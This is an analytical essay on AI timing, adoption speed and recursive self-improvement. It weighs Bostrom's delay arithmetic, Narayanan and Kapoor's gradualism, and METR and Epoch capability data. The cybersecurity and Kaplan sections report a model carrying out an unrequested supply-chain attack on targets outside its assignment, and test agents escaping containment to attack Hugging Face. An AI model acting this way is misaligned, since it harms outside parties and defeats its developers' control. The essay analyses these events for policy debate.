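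People who make this case assume that harm will appear early enough for people to correct it. Zuckerberg notes that people have been able to make dangerous compounds for decades and have rarely caused serious harm with them. He would change strategy if AI led to harmful cases. Waiting for such cases is reasonable if the early ones are small, but it fails if the first is a catastrophe or involves an open-weight model, whose copies nobody can recall.

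### What a year's delay costs in lives

The delay argument does not depend on who controls AI, and it can be quantified. Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of a world population of roughly 8.2 billion.

Assume that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths. A one-year delay then costs 6.2 million lives. If the delay also lowers the chance of human extinction by Δ*p*, it saves Δ*p* × 8.2 billion lives on average. Counting only people now alive, it breaks even when

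Δ*p* = (0.1 × 62 million) / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.00076

This is 0.076 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,300. The answer is nearly the same if the cures arrive gradually, because the delay postpones every stage by a year.

Whether a cut of that size is plausible depends on how large the initial risk is. If it is 10%, as Coxon estimated, a year's delay need only reduce it to about 9.92% to break even on this count. If the risk is 0.1%, the delay must remove three quarters of it. If the risk is below 0.076%, a year's delay cannot break even on this count, even if it removes the risk entirely.

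The result also changes with the assumed benefits:

| What a year's delay costs | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even | About |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of a year's deaths | 0.0076 points | 1 in 13,000 |
| 10% of a year's deaths | 0.076 points | 1 in 1,300 |
| 50% of a year's deaths | 0.38 points | 1 in 260 |
| All of a year's deaths | 0.76 points | 1 in 130 |
| 10% of deaths, counted in years of life | 0.019 points | 1 in 5,300 |
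| The same, plus a 1% better year for everyone | 0.044 points | 1 in 2,300 |

The last two rows count years of life because many of the people who die each year are old, while extinction would also kill children. The assumption is that each person AI saves gains 10 years and that the average person would lose 40 to extinction. The final row adds benefits other than survival, such as Zuckerberg's example of a patient tutor for a child whose parents cannot pay for one. A year that is 1% better for 8.2 billion people is worth 82 million years of life. That is more than the 62 million years from the prevented deaths, so anyone making the delay argument should not rely on cures alone.

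Supporters of a slowdown can reply that it wouldn't have to delay every benefit. Zuckerberg cites open models of cells and proteins from Biohub, the research organisation he founded with his wife Priscilla Chan, as tools that already help scientists design drugs. A limit on training general-purpose frontier models could leave these specialised models alone. If these specialised models could provide half of the benefit in the table's second row without further frontier training, the break-even cut would fall to 0.038 points.

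But the calculation assumes that a delay reduces the risk. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could increase it. For example, a pause that comes too early could make people less willing to pause when it matters. If a delay makes extinction more likely, it increases expected deaths both from the wait itself and from extinction.

### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Bostrom reaches a stronger conclusion by assuming far greater benefits. He argues that people who compare superintelligence to Russian roulette forget that everyone alive will die anyway. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who must choose between a dangerous operation and leaving the disease to eventually kill them.

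He supposes that the average person has 40 years left. With superintelligent medicine, everyone's yearly risk of death might fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%, according to a table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

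These figures compare launching now with never launching, whereas most supporters of slowing want to launch later. Bostrom therefore also calculates how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

Here *p*₀ is the risk today and *r* is the rate at which safety research lowers it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before superintelligence and *m*₁ after it. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the wait is 9.4 years.

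One of Bostrom's inputs makes waiting look too harmful. He sets *m*₀ at 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year, so that the average person has 40 years left. But 2.5% of 8.2 billion people is 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the number implied by his own daily figure. The world's real death rate is lower because most people are not old, and it is the better guide for short delays. If *m*₀ is 0.76%, the best wait in the 20% case rises from eight months to about eleven years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, since the people now alive would age during the wait and die at a higher rate, but the best wait is still likely to be several years.

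Bostrom supports some pauses. He advises developing a highly capable system quickly and then waiting before deploying it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He expects safety research to progress fastest once the system exists, because researchers can then study it directly. In one of his scenarios, where such a system already exists, the best pause is 1.3 years if the system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and 6.3 years if the chance is 80%.

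This advice conflicts with the access argument. During Bostrom's pause, only the developer can use the most powerful system in the world, which is the situation Zuckerberg considers most dangerous. Someone who wants both to save lives by developing AI quickly and to prevent a concentration of power has to decide which matters more at that stage.

### Whose lives count, and who loses most

Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than the young and comfortable do, because they have less to lose if it goes wrong and many may not live to benefit if it comes later. If policy gives extra weight to the worse off, as many theories of justice recommend, the best date for superintelligence moves earlier. Poor countries have younger populations, but he finds that this does not fully offset their shorter lives.

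Bostrom considers the objection that people who have lived seventy years have already had a full life, which would favour longer delays. He answers with a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. These patients clearly valued their remaining time, but the study does not show how large a risk to their grandchildren they would accept to extend it. Bostrom acknowledges that concern for grandchildren can change what an old person wants.

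The claim about the poor also depends on whether they would receive the benefits. People who cannot afford existing medicines may not be able to afford new ones, but they would face the same risk of extinction as everyone else. A plan to pay for treatment in poor countries would considerably strengthen the delay argument.

Bostrom's paper and the break-even calculation both count only people now alive, which is their most disputed assumption. If future generations count as well, extinction would mean losing far more than 8.2 billion lives, and a much smaller cut in risk would justify a year's delay. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile on that view. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a participant defending the paper said they would not endorse its narrower standpoint all things considered. Bostrom writes that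 his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that humanity as a whole might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. An ageing executive who hopes to live for centuries might therefore choose a faster pace than is best for everyone else.

### Who has a commercial interest

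Zuckerberg has an obvious financial interest in this argument. Meta competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, which Griffin and Wagner describe as the clear leaders, and free or open models can attract their customers. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* points out that the August essay leaves out advertising, Meta's main source of income, which brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter. Huang's Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train and run AI, so it earns more when they all move quickly.

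Companies on the other side of the debate also have a commercial interest. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, and Gupta reports that both have faced scrutiny for lobbying US lawmakers against Chinese open-source models. Restrictions on open-weight models would remove some of their cheapest competitors.

Howard made the access and power arguments in 2023, three years before Zuckerberg's essay, and had no frontier model to sell. Bostrom's paper doesn't promote a product either. Zuckerberg's motives are a good reason to doubt his promises about what Meta will do, but not to reject Howard's or Bostrom's arguments.

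## The case that AI progress is gradual and limited by the physical world

Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor doubt that more capable AI models will quickly bring either the benefits or the dangers that others expect. People who worry that a slowdown would do harm expect better models to improve medicine and advice fairly soon, and many supporters of a slowdown expect danger to follow just as quickly. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay, compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform industry.

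They call AI "normal" in the sense that it will affect society the way other powerful technologies have, through a long chain of steps that people can influence. Narayanan told the podcast host Yascha Mounk that AI may still matter as much as electricity or the industrial revolutions did.

### From a better model to a changed economy

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) divides AI progress into four stages. First, researchers improve what models can do. Companies then build products on the models, such as coding agents. People learn to work with these products, and finally organisations reorganise around them. Narayanan expects the last stage to take decades and says it has hardly begun, even in software.

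His main example is the factory. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove every machine through belts and gears. When electricity arrived, owners swapped the engine for an electric one and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, after owners learned to bring power to each machine separately and to lay out the building as an assembly line. They also had to change how they trained and hired workers.

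Prospect, a British magazine, cites two obstacles to AI from the essay. Systems that predict sepsis in hospital patients have often failed in real use, and self-driving cars have taken longer than expected because unusual situations keep arising on the road. Narayanan and Kapoor summarize another of their essays, *AGI is not a milestone*, as claiming that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts.

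Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when companies develop it, so there is less reason to "fret" about how fast capabilities grow. They would rather prepare institutions to respond quickly to effects that nobody predicted. A pause in training would act on development, which worries them less than deployment.

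If AI changes the world gradually, a pause in training would do less harm than its opponents say. Hospitals that need decades to make full use of today's models would lose few cures by waiting an extra year for better ones. An opponent of a slowdown therefore has trouble arguing both that AI will change the world gradually and that a short delay would cause millions of deaths.

Their forecast could hold even if models keep improving. The disappointing launch of GPT-5 in 2025 won them new readers, but they said it was no evidence for their view, and that a breakthrough the next day would be no evidence against it. The mathematical results of 2026 therefore do not refute them. But if no new model can count against their view, the best way to test it is to measure how fast people adopt AI and what changes when they do.

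### How quickly firms are adopting AI

*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI, measured by the same Census Bureau question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace of 6 percentage points a year, reaching 80% would take almost ten years. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, which is steepest in the middle, and fitting one to the same two figures gives about seven years. Two data points are too few to tell which estimate is right. Either way, adoption would take longer than the months between new frontier models, but less than the 40 years that factories needed.

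The Census figure is a poor measure of how much a firm uses AI. A company that drafts one advertisement with a chatbot and a company that has rebuilt its whole business around agents may both answer yes. Narayanan and Kapoor stress the difference between having access to a tool and using it. OpenAI first released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, in 2024. Almost a year later, they write, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. That share rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the model for the user, so part of the delay came from the product's design and ended as soon as the design changed.

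Large companies have moved faster. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published that August, the consulting firm McKinsey reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents who saw any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This would fit with firms buying AI tools long before they learn to reorganise around them. But the tools could also do less than their makers claim, or competition could be forcing firms to pass the savings on to customers. Profit figures alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, and the survey answers are only respondents' own estimates.

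Firms were free to use the newest models, so outdated technology does not explain these numbers. They are good evidence that AI had not transformed most businesses by mid-2026, but weaker evidence about the next ten years, because firms might adopt a more reliable agent much faster.

### Why a stronger model may not finish the job faster

Narayanan's research group measured whether agents are becoming more reliable, using models that three leading companies had released over roughly two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. An agent that is 70% accurate may complete the same 70% of tasks every time, in which case a firm can safely give it those tasks. Or it may fail unpredictably on three in ten attempts at any task. If a job needs ten such tasks in a row, the unpredictable agent finishes it correctly about 3% of the time. Narayanan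 says none of the agent benchmarks his group examined distinguished between these two kinds of agent.

Even a perfectly reliable agent speeds up only the part of the work it does. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that somebody can answer for. Writing and debugging took perhaps a third of the time to begin with. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

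1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*]

Under what computer scientists call Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a project is limited in its effect by the time the other parts take. If coding takes one third of a project's time, an agent that codes ten times as fast makes the whole project only 1.43 times as fast, and an agent that codes instantly makes it 1.5 times as fast.

This limit holds only if AI doesn't speed up the other two thirds of the work. If AI sped up 90% of the work tenfold, the whole job would go more than five times as fast. Narayanan thinks the deciding and delivering parts are, if anything, growing. *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026) quotes a passage from the Mounk interview in which Narayanan predicts that AI will take over every task that people can specify precisely. He expects people to keep the work that nobody can specify, including deciding what to do next, because they won't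 want to trust AI with unforeseen situations.

Employment figures have so far supported this view. Narayanan recalls that Geoffrey Hinton predicted about ten years ago that radiologists would be practically extinct within five years, but their number has grown. AI translation came close to human quality almost a decade ago, and the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. These cases show that a machine can master the central task of a job without eliminating the job. However, they mostly involve narrow systems, and they do not show what would happen if an AI could also do the job's other tasks.

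### Where intelligence gets quick answers

Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, expects limits for a different reason. His column in The Korea Times, which News India Times also carried, credits AI's success in mathematics and coding to quick, clear feedback. He draws on the history of invention to defend this argument.

Mukunda compares two attempts to fly in 1903. Samuel Langley had $50,000 from the government and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers'. He trusted a design that had worked in small models, and his aircraft fell into the Potomac. The Wrights had tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel and built an aircraft that the pilot had to keep correcting in flight. Mukunda argues that they won because they made more corrections, not because they were cleverer.

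The Manhattan Project illustrates the need for materials. The historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that Los Alamos, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, took about 4% of the project's cost. Plants that produced uranium and plutonium took 80%. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that scientists alone could not have produced a bomb, but that there would have been no bomb without them. Someone who already has the materials may lack only the knowledge.

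Mukunda also expects progress to slow as people and machines solve the easier problems. He cites a study by the Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, who found that doubling the density of computer chips takes over 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This is good evidence that ideas get harder to find. But the industry kept doubling chip density for decades by adding researchers, so progress can remain exponential even as each step gets harder. Whether it does depends on whether the supply of researchers can keep growing, which AI might make possible.

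Medicine is the strongest example of a physical limit. Narayanan points out that clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years, which no computer can simply skip. A cure that AI designed this year might reach most patients in the late 2030s. After that wait, medical progress as a whole could still be fast. Suppose one candidate drug in ten succeeds in trials, and better predictions raise this to five in ten. Each trial would take as long as before, but the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs. Mukunda accepts that intelligence could improve the success rate in this way.

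These delays protect people less well against deliberate harm. Much of the time in drug development goes into making sure a treatment is safe, which someone who wants to hurt people has no reason to do. A criminal using AI to break into a network does not have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is mostly by careful organisations, so it is a better guide to AI's benefits and its effect on jobs than to its misuse.

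### Is mathematics a special case?

The Royal Society Fellows expect AI's strength in mathematics to extend to other technical fields. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, gives reasons to doubt this in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, recorded before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Three years earlier, Patel had asked him whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, would be able to do anything a human can. Sanderson said it would be one more benchmark, and Patel now concedes that Sanderson was right.

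Sanderson describes AI's abilities as spiky, with mathematics as one of the spikes, and says the same unevenness appears within mathematics. At the 2024 Olympiad, an AI system solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, mostly by brute force, but struggled with combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangement. He says AI would have won gold if one of that year's two combinatorics problems had been a geometry problem instead. It is risky to assume that AI's skill in mathematics will carry over to biology if its skill in geometry did not carry over to combinatorics.

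The gaps can close quickly, however. FrontierMath's hardest tier went from almost unsolved to saturated in little more than a year, so a weakness one year is little evidence of a weakness the next. Patel disagrees with Sanderson. He thinks mathematics is ahead of other fields and that whatever happens there will show what is coming elsewhere.

Sanderson suggested that if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, how it did so would matter more than the fact that it had. The answer might come from a link between two distant fields. The physicist Freeman Dyson once recognised a formula about the zeros of the zeta function because it also describes the energy levels of atomic nuclei. An AI that knows both fields should be good at noticing such links, but most office work does not consist of finding them. Or the proof might need a large body of new ideas, as Fermat's Last Theorem did. Developing those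 ideas seemed to Sanderson a different skill from the ones models had shown, though still not what he would need from a video editor.

The proof now exists, but nobody understands it well enough yet to say which kind it is. Patel had also asked whether AI might solve a Millennium problem while still being unable to do much ordinary work. So far that appears to be so, since most US firms were not using AI at all in the summer of 2026.

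### Tests in cybersecurity and biology

Cybersecurity is the Fellows' best example. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that models were improving on its cyber tasks even faster than the trend since 2024 had suggested. The report predates GPT-6 Astra, so it may already understate what models can do.

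In September the institute reported on tests of an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In a simulated network, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install). Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside its assignment. Astra completed the attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. These figures depend on inclination as well as ability, because a model that could have completed the attack but never tried counts as a failure. They are therefore more useful as a minimum for what each model can do than as a measure of how much better Astra is. A simulation also lacks the people who defend a real network.

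These results show that AI is advancing fast in hacking as well as in mathematics. But hacking also gives quick feedback, so Mukunda's argument predicts strong results there. The results support the Fellows' view of hacking but don't show that the skill extends to fields with slow feedback.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in a biology laboratory with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. One group could use AI models, while the other had only the internet. Both attempted tasks modelled on laboratory work with viruses. On the main outcome, completing the workflow, there was no significant difference between the groups: four of 77 people succeeded with AI, and five of 76 without it.

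So few people succeeded that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed about thirteen or fourteen for the difference to be statistically significant. The AI group did better on most of the individual tasks. For example, 69% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, although this difference also fell just short of significance. The result is good evidence that models of that period did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it does not rule out a moderate benefit. The trial also did not cover experts, who might need help with only one difficult step.

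The models in the biology trial date from mid-2025, before any of the famous mathematical results. As of October 2026, apparently nobody had published a similar trial with that year's models. The cyber tests did use 2026 models, so AI may be weaker in biology because laboratory feedback is slow and the work needs practised hands, or the difference may come from the biology trial's older models. Repeating that trial with current models would help to separate the two explanations. Until then, the Fellows' inference has good support in cybersecurity but little direct support in biology, where the lack of recent evidence should not be very reassuring.

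### Kaplan's argument that AI is a product

Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, has said that something like artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human breadth, may already exist. But he told Mounk that he would rank the danger of AI wiping out humanity with the danger of aliens landing tomorrow. He considers biological and perhaps nuclear war real existential risks, and thinks people fear AI mainly because of science fiction.

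Kaplan would treat AI like any other product that can injure people. A toy's maker may not foresee that a child could choke on it, but nobody concludes that the toy meant harm. He applies the same reasoning to the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. He says OpenAI deliberately switched off the safety controls for a test, which he considers reasonable, as an engineer might cut a car's brake line to see what happens. By his account, the thousand or so agents were copies of a single program, run in parallel to save time, and the test environment then failed to contain them. Kaplan argues that stories of a breakout distract from OpenAI's "incompetence and negligence".

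He is probably right that better engineering would have prevented the attack, and his account is a useful correction to stories about a rebellion. But it also shows that one of the most experienced companies in the industry failed to contain a program it was testing. People who worry about loss of control fear that a program will pursue a goal in ways its developer did not intend and cannot stop. This could happen even if the program has no human motives, and a careless developer makes it more likely.

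The comparison with aliens is weaker. Nobody is spending hundreds of billions of dollars to bring aliens here, and a fear that comes from films can still be justified. Kaplan's view of AI as a product also supports some of the measures that advocates of a slowdown want. Regulators often keep a product off the market until its maker has tested it properly, and applying such a rule to a frontier model would delay its release.

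Kaplan's example is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor too. The agents caused harm during a test, before OpenAI had sold the system to anyone, so slow adoption by customers offered no protection. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* finds the same difference between Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project. AI improves through repeated contact with real-world users in the essay, whereas in the scenario a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation inside its laboratory.

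The AI Futures Project's rebuttal, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor say their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. Evidence about firms and profits supports only the economic argument. The safety argument depends on whether developers can control powerful systems, and the Hugging Face attack counts against it, at least as a description of how companies behaved in 2026.

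They also describe their view as "as much a prescription as a prediction". They think the limits on AI's power should lie outside the systems, for example in laws and professional rules. These limits will last only if people maintain them. A company that gave its agents free use of money, laboratories and networks to beat a competitor would remove some of the delays the forecast relies on.

### Where optimists and pessimists part

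Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to find out what such disputes are about. They collected the views on AI that guests expressed on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview show, between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, independently broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 compared the two versions and made the final decision. The models also labelled every premise as a fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement.

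For existential risk, the researchers compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. The two conclusions were incompatible in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. The researchers then looked for the root of each disagreement, a point that would remain in dispute even if the two speakers settled everything else. Claims about causes made up 40% of the roots and forecasts 26%, both well above their share of the premises. Factual claims made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the roots, and value judgements made up only 11% of the roots. Optimists and pessimists mostly agreed that extinction would be terrible and disagreed about what AI will do.

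In one pair, the computer scientist Yann LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, starting with systems as smart as a cat, so that engineers can add safeguards as it develops. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven points of disagreement between the two men, four of which would disappear if they agreed on whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.

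Koçak and her colleagues also grouped the reasons guests gave for their views on how quickly decisive capability could emerge. The table shows how many separate lines of argument were behind each reason.

| Side | Reason | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Optimists | There is no credible path to superintelligence soon | 10 |
| | Extinction scenarios rest on models of AI that are too simple | 3 |
| | Step-by-step development lets people add safeguards | 2 |
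| | Computing hardware takes years to build | 2 |
| | Improving one part of a complex system creates bottlenecks elsewhere | 1 |
| | AI could not survive without people | 1 |
| | AI gives little help with biological weapons | 1 |
| | The Earth has too little energy and material for runaway AI | 1 |
| Pessimists | Technology grows faster than human wisdom and oversight | 11 |
| | Self-improving AI escapes control | 10 |
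| | Capabilities advance faster than safety work | 9 |
| | Companies scale up systems that are not yet safe | 4 |
| | Complex systems break easily | 1 |

Only 4 of the 21 optimistic arguments concern hardware, bottlenecks or resources, the physical limits that Mukunda and Narayanan emphasise. The most common reason for optimism was that guests saw no path to superintelligence. All the interviews predate AI's most famous mathematical results, so guests who relied on that reason may be less confident now. Better proofs don't speed up slow clinical trials or slow firms, so the less common argument, about physical limits, has probably held up better.

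Of the 35 pessimistic arguments, 20 are about technology advancing faster than wisdom, oversight or safety work. Steady progress could produce such a gap, so an opponent who proves that there will be no intelligence explosion still has to answer these arguments.

The counts show which arguments are popular among one podcast's guests, not which are correct. The extraction seems fairly accurate. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments, and both accepted 196 without reservation. But deciding which disagreements are fundamental still depends largely on language models' judgement.

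Koçak and colleagues hope that disputes about forecasts will shrink as evidence comes in. Narayanan and Kapoor have seen the opposite in the debate over how fast AI is being adopted, where people on each side seem to grow more certain as more data appears. They plan to turn their leaderboard for AI agents into an early warning system for when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. They also accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

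## Whether AI progress is speeding itself up

AI systems already help build their successors. At Anthropic and OpenAI, they write code, run experiments and monitor the training of new models. Each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, so whether this makes progress accelerate depends on whether better AI adds enough research effort to compensate.

### A feedback model in one equation

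Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured so that software with twice the *A* gets the same results from half as much computing. Suppose that its growth rate is proportional to *A* to some power *k*:

(1/*A*) · d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *A*^*k*

The constant *c* sets the initial speed. The exponent *k* is how much AI adds to research effort minus how fast ideas get harder to find. For example, suppose AI does the research, so each doubling of *A* doubles research effort, but also makes the next percentage gain about 1.4 times as hard to find. The first effect counts as 1 and the second as 0.5, because 2^0.5 is about 1.4. This gives *k* = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

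Every doubling then takes 2^(−*k*) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next ones take this many months:

| Doubling | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 0 | *k* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 17 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 34 |
| Fifth | 3 | 12 | 48 |
| All five | 34 | 60 | 135 |
| Endless doublings | 41 | no limit | no limit |

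With *k* = 0.5, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, and the total time for all doublings never exceeds 12 / (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. With *k* = 0, growth is an ordinary exponential. With *k* = −0.5, progress slows even if AI helps with research the whole time, because ideas get harder to find faster than the help grows. Evidence that AI speeds up research is therefore not yet evidence of an intelligence explosion.

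Forethought's 2025 paper on a software intelligence explosion argued, in effect, that *k* could be above zero once AI does the research. Past data cannot settle this, because AI contributed almost nothing to research until recently. Even if *k* was negative for decades, it could still turn positive.

### Why the runaway case would stop

If *k* stayed at 0.5, the tenth doubling would take 16 days and the twentieth about 12 hours. But researchers test their ideas by training models. A large training run can take weeks or months, and software cannot double in 12 hours if testing a change takes that long.

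If experiments keep any doubling from taking less than three months, the *k* = 0.5 path reaches that limit at the fifth doubling and then continues at the same pace, which multiplies the level of software by 16 every year. The limit turns runaway growth into fast exponential growth, at a rate that depends on the minimum doubling time. Better software might also shorten that minimum by reducing the resources each experiment needs.

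For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere about such limits in August and September 2025. Computing power came up as a limit in 11 interviews. AI agents that do research need the same chips as the experiments they propose and the company's paying customers. Five researchers mentioned data, and one of them thought it would determine how far AI could improve itself.

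Another interviewee thought the decisive step was for a model to judge its own answers. Until then, people have to sort good ideas from bad ones, so their time limits the pace however many ideas the model produces. Fifteen of the 25 interviewees distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI.

### Longer tasks, and a test that ran out

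The best-known measure of the speed of AI progress comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley. AI models outgrow most tests too quickly for any one of them to show a long-term trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR got around this by timing human experts on tasks from several tests, which took them between one second and about eight hours. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

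METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put that horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months, a 3.3-fold rise each year. Since 2024 it had doubled every 89 days, a rise of about 17-fold each year. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months, an eightfold rise each year.

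A shorter doubling time can come from a one-time speedup rather than a feedback loop, which would keep shortening it. Epoch AI dates a speedup of about 40% in METR's series to October 2024 and links it to reasoning models. One new method could cause such a speedup even if AI did not help with the research.

METR's tasks can no longer measure the progress that followed. In the spring of 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos, and warned that its tasks give unreliable results above that length. It had also corrected its method in March, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The measure therefore became least reliable at about the time a feedback loop would have been easiest to detect.

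The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate required. At a 50% success rate, Opus 4.5's horizon was about five hours. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour.

Small gains in reliability can produce large gains in the horizon. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work. Its horizon, the length of task it has an even chance of finishing, is then about 3.1 hours. If the hourly risk falls by 5 percentage points a year, the horizon rises to 4.3 hours, then 6.6, then 13.5. In the fourth year the risk reaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite, even though the risk fell by the same amount every year. Explosive growth on METR's chart would therefore not prove that AI was speeding up its own development.

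### One change of pace in the Epoch index

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. The best score rose from 142.7 in December 2024, with OpenAI's o1, to 167 in September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra, or about 14 points a year. Epoch AI reports the same rate since September 2024 and describes the growth as linear. Models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year. An earlier speedup, in April 2024, made growth 90% faster.

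Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted results not used in the fitting. The curves included a straight line and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date, as in the *k* = 0.5 case. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models.

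AI-led research probably did not cause the change in April 2024. The best models at the time could complete only tasks that take a person minutes, and researchers had no agents that could do a day's work.

The steady line since then can be compared with the feedback model if each point on the index represents the same percentage gain in *A*. If *k* had been 0.5 since September 2024 and the first doubling had taken 12 months, growth after two years would have been 2.4 times as fast as at the start. Epoch's data show no acceleration close to that. This is good evidence against a strong feedback loop over the whole period, but weaker evidence about the last few months, when agents did much more of the work. The index also leaves out unreleased models.

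A steady line also doesn't prove that *k* is zero. AI companies have greatly increased their spending on chips and staff, and rising spending can keep growth exponential even as ideas get harder to find, as it did for chipmakers. In that case *k* could be negative, and progress would slow once spending stopped growing.

Revenue has accelerated more visibly. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, combined growth speeds up even if neither company's growth rate changes. For example, if one firm starts with revenue of 100 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts at 10 and grows tenfold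 a year, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year and 6.4-fold in the third.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

The evidence from unreleased models is different. METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, with access to employees, test scores and data on training compute. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

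Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to its own version of the Epoch index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Zvi quotes these findings in the newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement).

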